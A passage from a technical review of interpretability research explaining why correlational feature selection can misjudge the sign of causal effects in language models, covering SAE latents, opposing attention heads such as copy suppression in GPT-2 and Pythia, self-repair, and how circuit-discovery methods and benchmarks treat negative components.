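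|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, curvature | The slope across prompts differs from the slope at each prompt | Output x³, where x is −1 or 1; push x upwards | 1 | 3 |
| c, omitted variables | The probe's input rises and falls with activations that the edit leaves alone | Output x₂, where x₁ = x₂; add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| e, varying edits | The edit is larger on prompts where the model is more, or less, sensitive | Output x²/4, where x is 0 or 2; set x to 0 | −½ | −1 |

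In the first example, a straight line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. Curvature can also give the two slopes opposite signs. If the output is x³ − 2x, the line has a slope of −1 and the curve has a slope of 1 at both points.

The omitted-variable term explains the wrong sign in the two-coordinate example. The probe's coefficient describes prompts on which both coordinates rise together, a movement of (1, 1), while the edit is (1, 0). These movements differ by (0, 1). The dot product of that difference with (−1, 2), the gradient of 2x₂ − x₁, is 2, which is the whole gap between the predicted +1 and the actual −1. The same problem occurs in a real SAE when a concept is split between several latents, or when a latent is active at tokens that the probe does not read.

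The third term is zero for steering, because the edit is the same on every input. It matters for ablation, because SAE latents are inactive on most inputs. Suppose a latent is active on one prompt in ten, with an activation of 10. The gradient is −0.2 on that prompt and +0.1 on the other nine. Multiplying the average activation, 1, by the average gradient, 0.07, gives an estimated drop in output of 0.07 from ablation. But ablation affects only the prompt where the latent is active, and it raises the output there by 2, which is an average increase of 0.2 across the ten prompts. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, accounting for this reversed the estimated sign for 26 percent of the latents selected in GPT-2, 17 and 18 percent in two Gemma models, and 4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

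The last example in the table also shows why α is an imperfect target. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and has no effect on the rest, so the true average change is −½. The probe's prediction matches this exactly, while the gradient's is twice as large. A first-order effect is still an estimate, so it needs to be checked against real interventions.

### How often the sign is wrong

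Guo and colleagues made that check in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included recalling capital cities, completing antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and a separate 1,755 to measure effects. They measured behaviour as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within each task.

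They selected latents with FDFI, a feature-importance measure designed for features that depend on one another. They then zero-ablated each latent alone and compared the change with two predictions, one from the gradient on the same prompt and one from a probe that reads the latent's direction at the final token. In a second experiment, they chose the ten latents with the largest probe coefficients for each task and steered along each latent's write direction.

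| Comparison | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation: gradient has the right sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablation: probe has the right sign, counting a zero as wrong | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Ablation: probe and gradient have opposite signs, where neither is negligible | 11 of 24 | 26 of 107 | 74 of 180 | 3 of 20 |
| Steering: coefficient and effect have opposite signs | 50% | 43% | 21% | 40% |
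| Steering: coefficient and gradient have opposite signs, where both are statistically significant | 6 of 16 | 10 of 27 | 0 of 15 | 6 of 22 |

The second row, where the probe does worse than chance, overstates how often the sign is reversed. Many latents are never active at the final token, the only one the probe reads, so the probe predicts no change for them. The third row excludes these cases, and the signs are opposite in 15 to 46 percent of the rest, or 114 of 331 overall. This row compares the probe with the gradient instead of the measured ablation. The gradient is a reasonable substitute because it often has the right sign.

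Giving the probe the latent's average over all tokens removed nearly all the zero predictions, but between 16 and 54 percent of predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's, depending on the model and the kind of average.

In the steering experiment, the gradient had the right sign for all 380 pairings of a latent and a task. This is nearly true by definition, because the pushes were tiny and a gradient is the effect of a very small push. In a better test, each push was as large as the latent's highest activation. The gradient then had the right sign in 93 to 98 percent of cases, and the coefficient had the right sign in 50 to 76 percent. At five times that size, the gradient's error exceeded half the gradient's own value in 39 to 60 percent of cases.

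The fourth row needs a correction for noise because Guo and colleagues estimated the coefficients from small groups of prompts. They calculate that sampling noise alone would produce opposite signs in 48 to 49 percent of cases, even if every true coefficient equalled the effect, so the 50 percent for GPT-2 is not evidence of real reversals. The last row does provide such evidence, because it includes only latents whose coefficient and first-order effect both differ reliably from zero. Of these, 22 of 80 had opposite signs, though none of the 15 in Gemma-2-9B did. Among the latents that FDFI selected, 27 of 141 had opposite signs. The most defensible estimate from this work is that the sign is wrong in roughly a fifth to a quarter of clear cases.

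The coefficient's sign also depends on the probe's other inputs. When Guo and colleagues also gave the probe the same latent's values at other tokens, the coefficient for the final token changed sign in 108 of 361 cases, while the effect of steering stayed the same.

A whole direction can also have the opposite effect from the one its correlation suggests. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studies whether a model refuses questions about invented entities or makes up an answer. The difference between the average activations for real and invented entities separated the two perfectly. Adding this direction to the activations made the model refuse less often and fabricate more, the opposite of the intended effect. Ablating the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished the two kinds of question did not change the behaviour, which could mean that the neurons had no effect on it or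 that their effects cancelled out.

Sometimes the researcher's code discards the sign. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched learned features to known ones by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which treats a feature and its exact opposite as equally good matches. One match pointed the wrong way, with a weight of −0.82. Steering along it pushed the model into a region where the output is clipped at zero, so an effect that should have been positive measured exactly 0.0. The corrected steering function requires the sign as an input.

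### Whether the selected sets are mixed

These percentages compare a prediction with an effect, one latent at a time, so they don't measure the share of selected groups that are mixed. A probe could have the wrong sign for every latent in a group whose members all have effects in the same direction, or the right sign for every latent in a mixed group, which a ranking by absolute value would still put together. Computing the share of mixed groups would require the signed effect of every latent in every selected set. Guo and colleagues' appendices give totals and averages instead.

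In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.353, and ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, so both opposed the answer. Ablating the top ten together lowered it to 0.334.

On this prompt, the ten latents have gradient estimates of both signs. The top-ranked latent's estimate is +0.012 and the total for all ten is −0.043. Because the estimates are additive, the other nine must sum to −0.055. Guo and colleagues picked the example with a rule that required their own selection method to do better, so it is not evidence of how common such groups are.

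They also ablated whole sets of up to ten latents on held-out prompts. Ablating sets selected by correlation changed the log-probability by 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.31 to 2.17 for sets selected by gradient. The gradient method searched for the set with the largest absolute total effect, which favours latents with the same estimated sign. The correlational sets may have had small effects because the individual latents had weak effects or because their effects cancelled out, and the experiment does not show which.

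Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, come closer to measuring cancellation. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true, and studied a probe that detects the truth from the model's activations. They ranked SAE latents by how closely each latent's write direction aligns with the probe, and again by the average size of the gradient of the True-minus-False logit margin. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents.

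The researchers then cumulatively ablated the 126 latents that appeared in the top 1,024 of both rankings, starting with the most important. The model changed its answer on 31 percent of statements with 96 latents removed, but on only 10 percent with all 126 removed. The average signed margin fell from 2.28 to 0.10 and then recovered to 1.87.

The last 30 latents therefore undid most of the effect of the first 96. If the effects add up, the first 96 contributed a net +2.18 to the margin and the last 30 a net −1.77. The group's net-to-gross ratio is then at most 0.41 / 3.95, or about 0.10, because any cancellation within either part would lower it. Tiwari and colleagues also attribute the recovery to low-ranked latents that push the other way. They rule out a general breakdown because the model kept giving confident True or False answers. Interactions between the latents could have contributed,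 since the ablation was cumulative. Both rankings used absolute values.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

A latent can be active in the presence of a concept without making the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track what is in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. They score a latent on both using the twenty tokens that its write direction most promotes. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among these twenty. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measure how much more probable the twenty tokens become.

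They scored 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. High input scores typically occurred in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8, which responds to the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". Steering with a latent in layer 22 that has an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about hair.

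Selecting features by output score raised the score for SAE steering on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The paper's headline gain of two to three times is relative to the lower SAE scores that the benchmark's creators had reported.

This distinction mostly explains why correlational selection finds inert latents. A low output score usually means the latent has little effect on its listed tokens, not that it has the opposite effect. But some latents with high scores of both kinds promote the word that tends to follow the one they detect. For example, steering with a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses". Such a latent might have no effect, or a negative one, on a metric that counts the word "contact".

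*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) also found a difference between detection and control, in a larger comparison covering ten language models and 15 tasks. The methods that best detected a feature used activation values, while those that best changed the model's behaviour used gradients.

The information-gain and ablation scores also gave different results in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* The models had to copy an IP address or domain name from a record in the prompt, and each neuron was a single dimension of an attention head's output. The top neuron was the same under both scores in only one of five models. In three others, the top neurons were different but in the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads. The researchers suggest that several neurons carry overlapping copies of the signal. The comparison is about which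 neuron matters most, so it does not test whether the rankings would agree on the direction of an effect.

The same experiments do show that a correlation can change sign between datasets, which would reverse any direction of effect inferred from it. In Qwen3.5-9B, a detector that read only the neuron with the largest ablation effect perfectly separated prompts that asked for network information from other prompts. On records from a different source, it scored a random network prompt above a random trivia question only 28.5 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Single-neuron detectors fell below chance in three of the five models.

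### Selecting more features

SAE steering methods often infer the direction of each latent's effect from a correlation. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) examines four such methods. Each ranks latents by a correlational statistic, such as the difference in average activation. The steering vector adds the latents that are more active with the behaviour and subtracts those that are less active. This assumes that a latent that is more active with the behaviour also promotes it.

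Liu and colleagues varied the number of latents from 100 to 1,500. The success rate rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell for every method. They infer that the extra latents had little effect or a negative one. However, summing more latents can also produce a larger steering vector, so part of the decline may come from steering too strongly.

In another test, they kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets made this way steered better than the top 100. If the latents ranked 51 to 150 were equally useful, some sets would beat the top 100 by luck, so the result casts doubt on the order of the ranking but does not show that any latent pushes the wrong way. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a similar problem with mutual information, essentially the same measure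 as information gain. Good steering can require more than 50 latents in a single layer, and many of them are redundant, with minor effects that weaken the overall effect.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to add latents whose write directions resemble those of the top-ranked latents. This raised success rates by up to 4.5 percentage points, though many gains were below two points. The method may also make a group more uniform. Standard SAE latents never have negative activations, so two latents with similar write directions tend to push the same way.

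### Correlation as a first filter

Correlational scores can still be defended as meant only for finding candidates. Guo and colleagues agree that they remain useful for that purpose, and there is good evidence that they are. Liu and colleagues base their method on the observation that higher-scoring latents are, on average, more likely to be effective. On Gemma-2-2B, sets selected by FDFI had larger ablation effects than sets selected by gradient.

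Tiwari and colleagues ablated sets of sixteen latents and counted how often the model's answer changed. Their results also favour using the two kinds of information together.

| How the sixteen latents were selected | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe, including how active each latent is | 17.6% |
| In the top ranks for both probe alignment and gradient | 12.1% |
| Probe alignment alone | 6.1% |
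| Gradient size alone | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

The probe produced the most effective set once the selection accounted for how strongly each latent was active. Gradient size alone did no better than alignment alone. The gradient score left out activation, so it could rank a latent highly even if the latent was almost never active and ablating it removed nothing.

Filtering components by correlation misses those that matter but hardly vary, and later tests of the selected candidates cannot recover them. Yavuz found twelve such neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, which supported the right answer with a nearly constant signal. Correlation also doesn't show whether a candidate promotes or suppresses the behaviour. The neurons that sparse probes have linked to hallucination, for example, remain candidates until an intervention shows whether each one increases or reduces it, and that direction may hold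 only in some contexts.

Two steering methods do add a causal test. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects the latent in each layer whose activation correlates most with correct answers, and one version then prunes this set based on the model's validation accuracy under steering. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) also starts from correlations with correctness, but keeps a latent only if ablating it lowers accuracy or worsens calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy). A latent that harms accuracy can therefore pass the test by improving calibration, so the final set may still contain latents with opposing effects on accuracy.

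## Attention heads that work against each other

Attention heads provide some of the best evidence that opposing effects can be part of how a model computes, although a negative effect can also be an artefact of noise or a badly chosen contrasting input. In GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads each, some heads raise the logit of the right answer while others lower it on the same prompts. The heads that lower it reduce the model's average error on ordinary text.

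### The indirect object circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3 percent of sentences. Across all sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject.

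They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces what a head sends along one route through the network and leaves its other routes alone. Patching only the route to the logits measures a head's direct effect, without the changes it causes in later heads. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with three unrelated names. This led them to a circuit, a part of the network that carries out the task, containing 26 heads. It has three main steps:

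1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads pick up this signal and steer later heads away from the subject, "John".
3. Name mover heads, also at the end, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits. They called these negative name mover heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

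| | Name movers | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Logit difference after patching the direct route | Large fall | Large rise |
| Direct effect | Positive | Negative |
| Copying test | Raises the name it reads in over 95% of cases (average head: under 20%) | Lowers the name it reads in 98% of cases (average head: 12%) |

The copying test is independent of the patching experiment. Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended entirely to one name. They then checked whether that name was among the five tokens whose logits rose most or, for the negative heads, fell most. The test and the experiment give the same direction, so noise is unlikely to explain the negative effects.

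A head's attention, like a neuron's activation, does not by itself show whether the head's effect is positive or negative. A researcher who selected heads by their attention to names would therefore group all five heads together, even though some have positive effects and others negative.

Comparing a circuit's output with the full model's does not show whether the circuit includes the opposing heads. Wang and colleagues' full circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's logit difference, while a simpler circuit that left out the negative heads and several other heads came within 0.1. This matters for benchmarks that score circuits by how closely they match the full model's output.

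### How copy suppression works

The name "negative name mover" suggests a role specific to names. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 has a more general effect: it lowers the logit of a token that the model is about to repeat. They illustrate this with "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, and "love" already appears in the sentence.
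2. This prediction makes head 10.7 attend to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes against "love" and lowers its logit, so the correct word, "war", becomes more probable.

The weights support the second and third steps. For 96 percent of the vocabulary, a state that predicts a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. For 85 percent, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most. McDougall and colleagues also found that, in 78 percent of cases in web text where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed.

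They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, keeping only its attention to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted and the part of its output that lowers those tokens' logits. What remained accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The figure was only 45 percent for the absolute change in loss, so copy suppression is the head's main role but leaves much of its effect on individual predictions unexplained.

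Head 10.7 lowers the model's average loss on web text, although it worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them. Such mixed effects are common in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, where most heads have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. The indirect object sentences show only the harm done by head 10.7's suppression, because the name it suppresses is the right answer in all of them.

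The head also has a negative effect outside these sentences. When McDougall and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, head 10.7 suppressed the correct next token in the copy more than any other head did. Across several models, heads that scored high for suppression on one of the two tasks tended to score high on the other.

### The same mechanism can help or hurt

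Suppose a head lowers the right name's logit by s_right and the wrong name's by s_wrong. Its direct contribution to the logit difference is then

contribution = s_wrong − s_right

The head promotes the right answer if it suppresses the wrong name more than the right one, and opposes the right answer if it suppresses the right name more. For example, lowering the right name's score by 2 and the wrong name's by 0.5 changes the right name's score relative to the wrong name's by −1.5. Swapping the two reductions changes it by +1.5, although the head still only suppresses names.

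Both cases occur in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that copy suppression heads help Pythia models with the indirect object task. By the time these heads act, the model strongly predicts both names, and the heads lower the one that appears more often. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, describe the roles of individual heads in Pythia-160M's circuit:

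| Head in Pythia-160M | Name it lowers | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9 (copy suppression) | The wrong one | Helps |
| 9.5 (copy suppression) | The right one | Hurts |

A researcher who grouped these heads by mechanism would again have a mixed-sign group. The circuit also contains a negative name mover, head 9.1.

Such labels need checking. Earlier work had labelled another head in the same circuit a "previous token" head. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases.

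In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) measured the effect of head 8.9 directly by replacing each head's output in turn with its average. Replacing head 8.9 lowered the logit difference by 2.66 from its original 3.79, the largest drop for any head in the model. In the intact model, this head places 93 percent of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name. The most important suppressing heads in two larger Pythia models had effects of 1.76 and 1.59. Dahiya and Blondin looked for the most helpful head in each model, so these results do not show that suppressing heads usually help.

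GPT-2 Medium also seems to have some suppressing heads that help with the task and others that hurt. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that head 19.1, the most important head for the logit difference, attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers its logit. But when McDougall and colleagues searched the same model for copy suppression, the two heads that fitted best were among the three with the most negative effects on the task.

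The sign of a head's effect can also depend on the task. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium a list of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. Patching the inhibition heads, which help the model identify indirect objects, improved the logit difference by 1 to 3 percent. On the colour task, these heads attended to both the right and wrong colours, so they did not single out the wrong answers.

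### What self-repair does to a measured sign

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only about 5 percent, or roughly 0.18, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads changed their output and made up for most of the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

Part of the compensation came from eight "backup" heads, whose direct contributions to the right answer increased. Before the removal, four of them behaved much like name movers, while another mostly copied the repeated name. The rest of the compensation came from the negative name movers, which lowered the logit difference less than before. The direct effect of one of them, head 10.7, became positive.

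Copy suppression accounts for much of this reduction. Once the name movers no longer raise the right name, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution rose after the ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total rise. A change in a head's contribution from −1.5 to −0.5 raises the logit difference by as much as a change from 0 to 1.

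This explanation is incomplete. Even for the negative heads, part of the signal from the name movers lies outside the direction that represents the predicted name, and backup heads hardly depend on that direction.

Self-repair separates a component's direct contribution from its signed effect. Let c_i be the direct contribution of head i to the logit difference. If these contributions add up, removing a group K has the signed effect

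e_K = (sum of c_i in K) − R

where R is the total rise in the contributions of the remaining components. For the three name movers, R was nearly as large as their combined contribution, so e_K was close to zero. A small effect after ablation is therefore not evidence that the removed heads were doing little.

A hypothetical example shows what this means for the sign of each head's effect when heads are measured one at a time. Suppose a promoting head P adds 3 to the logit difference, a suppressing head N subtracts half of what P adds, and the rest of the model contributes 1.

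| Heads removed | Logit difference | Signed effect of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5 | |
| P | 1 | +1.5 |
| N | 1 + 3 = 4 | −1.5 |
| P and N | 1 | +1.5 |

The two single-head effects sum to zero, so the net-to-gross ratio is 0 and the heads appear to cancel. But removing both lowers the logit difference by 1.5, because N's effect is 0 instead of −1.5 once P is gone. P's signed effect is only half its direct contribution, since removing P also removes N's suppression.

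A sign measured by removing one head is therefore only valid while the other heads are intact. In the example, N's effect disappears when P is gone. In GPT-2 small, the direct effect of head 10.7 instead changed sign. Wang and colleagues did not establish why, but without the name movers, the head may suppress the wrong name more than the right one. Adding up single-head effects can thus give the wrong answer for a group. The same problem could affect heads that researchers label as driving or resisting hallucination based on single ablations.

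Opposing heads can also hide each other's effects. When McDougall and colleagues ablated head 10.7, the other negative head, 11.10, often suppressed the same token more strongly because 10.7 was no longer suppressing it. Ablating either head alone can therefore understate their combined effect against the answer.

### Why training produces suppressing heads

Wang and colleagues speculated that negative heads help the model hedge. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model's preferred token is right 90 percent of the time and a single alternative is right the rest of the time. The table shows the effect of lowering the preferred token's probability from 0.99 to 0.90.

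| Probability of the preferred token | Loss when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

A head that made this change would worsen nine in ten predictions but still reduce the average loss, so training could favour a head that usually lowers the probability of the right answer.

McDougall and colleagues found some support for this idea. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model's predictions more concentrated and increase its overconfidence, which is how far its predicted probabilities exceed its accuracy. Head 10.7 reduces both concentration and overconfidence, and has a stronger effect in this direction than any other head. They also write that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts their result and is probably a mistake. Better calibration could be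 a side effect of the head rather than the reason it formed.

Their second theory is that these heads correct naive copying. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely than usual to appear again, so early heads may learn to predict repetition too readily. Words such as "of" and "the" do not become more likely after appearing once, and head 10.7 suppresses them least. But McDougall and colleagues point out that this also fits the hedging theory, since the model may predict such words less confidently.

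A third theory concerns models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits, as GPT-2 does. Such a model has a built-in tendency to predict the current token again, which a suppressing head could counteract. This cannot be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair is caused by dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network during training. But the Pythia models were trained without dropout, so it cannot be necessary for the part of self-repair that comes from copy suppression.

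McDougall and colleagues proposed testing the naive-copying theory by checking when the two behaviours appear during training. Dahiya and Blondin provide such evidence from Pythia-160M, which preferred the repeated name after 2,000 training steps and chose correctly only 32 percent of the time, worse than guessing. They identified 21 heads that made the answer worse. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead, which confirms that they were copying.

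At that stage, head 8.9 placed less than 1 percent of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and barely affected that name's logit. A thousand steps later, it placed 85 percent there, and the model had begun to recover. Dahiya and Blondin also put the fully trained weights of head 8.9 into the early model and changed nothing else. This raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35 percent of the way to its value at the end of training.

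Two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained independently showed the same order. At step 1,500, replacing the head that later became the main suppressor had almost no effect. By the end of training, replacing it lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other, so the suppressing head helped with the task in both.

These results fit the theory that suppression develops to correct copying, but the order alone does not establish it. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data could produce the same order. They suggest distinguishing the two explanations by altering how copying develops during training and measuring whether suppression changes with it.

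## How circuit-finding methods treat negative components

Wang and colleagues found the negative name mover heads by tracing a circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. Automated methods score every connection in a model and keep the highest-scoring ones. They may keep or drop a component that opposes the behaviour, depending on whether they rank connections by signed or absolute scores and on how the researcher judges the finished circuit.

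### Scoring edges and keeping the largest

These methods treat a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge is the route by which one node's output reaches a later node's input. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. A typical method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with different names, and record the activations in both runs.
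2. Score each edge by its effect on the behaviour metric.
3. Keep the edges with the highest scores. These form the circuit.
4. Run the model on the original prompt, give every other edge its counterfactual value, and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

The usual score for step 2 is edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the attribution formula to an edge from node i to node j:

s_ij = (a_i − a′_i) · ∂m/∂h_j

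Here a_i and a′_i are node i's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, and h_j is node j's input. EAP-IG, a more accurate version, uses integrated gradients starting from the counterfactual prompt.

For step 4, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component at its counterfactual value. At f = 0 the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and at f = 1 it has the same logit difference as the full model. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because a circuit without the opposing edges may prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

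Step 3 can rank edges by signed score or by absolute score. Ranking by signed score puts promoting edges first and opposing edges last. Small circuits then contain only edges with positive estimates and don't show that other parts of the model oppose the answer. Ranking by absolute score orders both kinds of edges by strength alone, so the circuit may be a mixed-sign group.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced EAP in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores. This ranking can include edges that oppose the right answer. For example, in a small model that predicts argument names in Python documentation, they examined an outlying edge with a large score. Patching it slightly raised the logit difference, so the edge opposed the right answer, though less strongly than its score implied.

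### Why a divergence hides direction

ACDC, an earlier automated method, by default uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rather than a task metric. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they match and positive otherwise. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, removing one edge at a time. After each removal, it computes the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the remaining circuit's. If the divergence has increased by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays out.

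For example, suppose that a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.90.

| Edge removed | Probability of the right answer | Signed effect on the logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | | 0 |
| Promoting edge | 0.80 | +0.81 | 0.037 |
| Opposing edge | 0.96 | −0.98 | 0.034 |
| Both | 0.91 | −0.17 | 0.001 |

The two edges have nearly the same divergence but opposite effects. With τ = 0.01, ACDC keeps both and doesn't indicate that they differ. With τ = 0.035, the result depends on which edge ACDC tests first. If it starts with the promoting edge, it keeps that edge and removes the opposing one. If it starts with the opposing edge, it removes both, because once the opposing edge is gone, removing the promoting edge brings the prediction back towards the full model's. Conmy and colleagues report that the order of testing changed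 the result in one of their experiments.

ACDC can also use the logit difference, in which case it removes any edge whose removal does not reduce performance, including every opposing edge. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered the indirect object circuit less well with the logit difference than with KL divergence. Their hand-traced reference circuit contains the negative heads, so losing them could explain part of the gap, but the comparison does not isolate their effect.

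Plain attribution patching cannot use KL divergence because, as Syed and colleagues point out, the divergence is at its minimum in the intact model, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero. EAP-IG avoids this by also taking gradients at points other than the intact model, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) warns that EAP-IG with KL divergence can miss components with important negative effects. One possible reason is that the sign of an edge's effect on the divergence depends on the rest of the circuit. Restoring an opposing edge moves the circuit further from the full model if the circuit favors the right answer too weakly, but closer if it favors the answer too strongly.

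Changing the metric or the method does not reliably solve the problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of metric and method find different sets of heads on the indirect object task, and that none recovers the whole known circuit.

### Two definitions of a good circuit

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted circuits that perform the task well, while others wanted every component with a measurable effect, whether helpful or harmful. Their benchmark therefore has two metrics, both computed from a curve of faithfulness at ten circuit sizes between 0.1 and 100 percent of the model:

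- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

The benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. To see why, suppose four components have additive effects of +6 (A), −4 (B), +3 (C) and −1 (D), so the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the empty circuit has 0.

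| Components kept | Signed ranking | Faithfulness | Absolute ranking | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.50 | A | 1.50 |
| 2 | A, C | 2.25 | A, B | 0.50 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 2.00 | A, B, C | 1.25 |
| 4 | All | 1.00 | All | 1.00 |
| **CPR** | | **1.56** | | 0.94 |
| **CMD** | | 0.81 | | **0.44** |

The signed ranking scores better on CPR because it adds the components that lower the logit difference later, while the absolute ranking scores better on CMD because B offsets some of the excess from A and C.

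A method's two scores on the benchmark can therefore come from different circuits. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03, but the CPR comes from the signed ranking and the CMD from the absolute one. Uniform gradient sampling, which trains a mask over the edges to preserve the model's behaviour, has the same CMD but a CPR of only 0.97. Mueller and colleagues consider the lower CPR unsurprising, since the method does not specifically select components that help.

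### Objections to CMD

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) object in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that CMD can penalize a method for correctly detecting negative components. Strongly negative components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness.

This does not happen in the example above, where the strongest component is positive. But suppose the effects are −4, +3, +3 and +2, which also add up to 4. A method that estimates all four correctly adds the negative component first, so its circuits have faithfulness −1, −0.25, 0.5 and 1, and its CMD is 1.06. A method that misses the negative component and ranks it last has faithfulness 0.75, 1.5, 2 and 1, and a better CMD of 0.56. The accurate method scores worse because components are added one at a time by absolute size, and an opposing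 component improves the match only if the components it offsets are already in the circuit.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes how gradients pass backwards through the network. For example, it flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, because ordinary gradients understate the effect of an attention score when other positions can supply the same information. GIM raised the average CPR from EAP-IG's 1.56 to 2.13, but its CMD was similar to EAP-IG's. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive effects from negative ones, which CMD does not measure because it uses absolute scores. That would fit both results, but they did not check the signs against exact patching.

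### Objections to CPR

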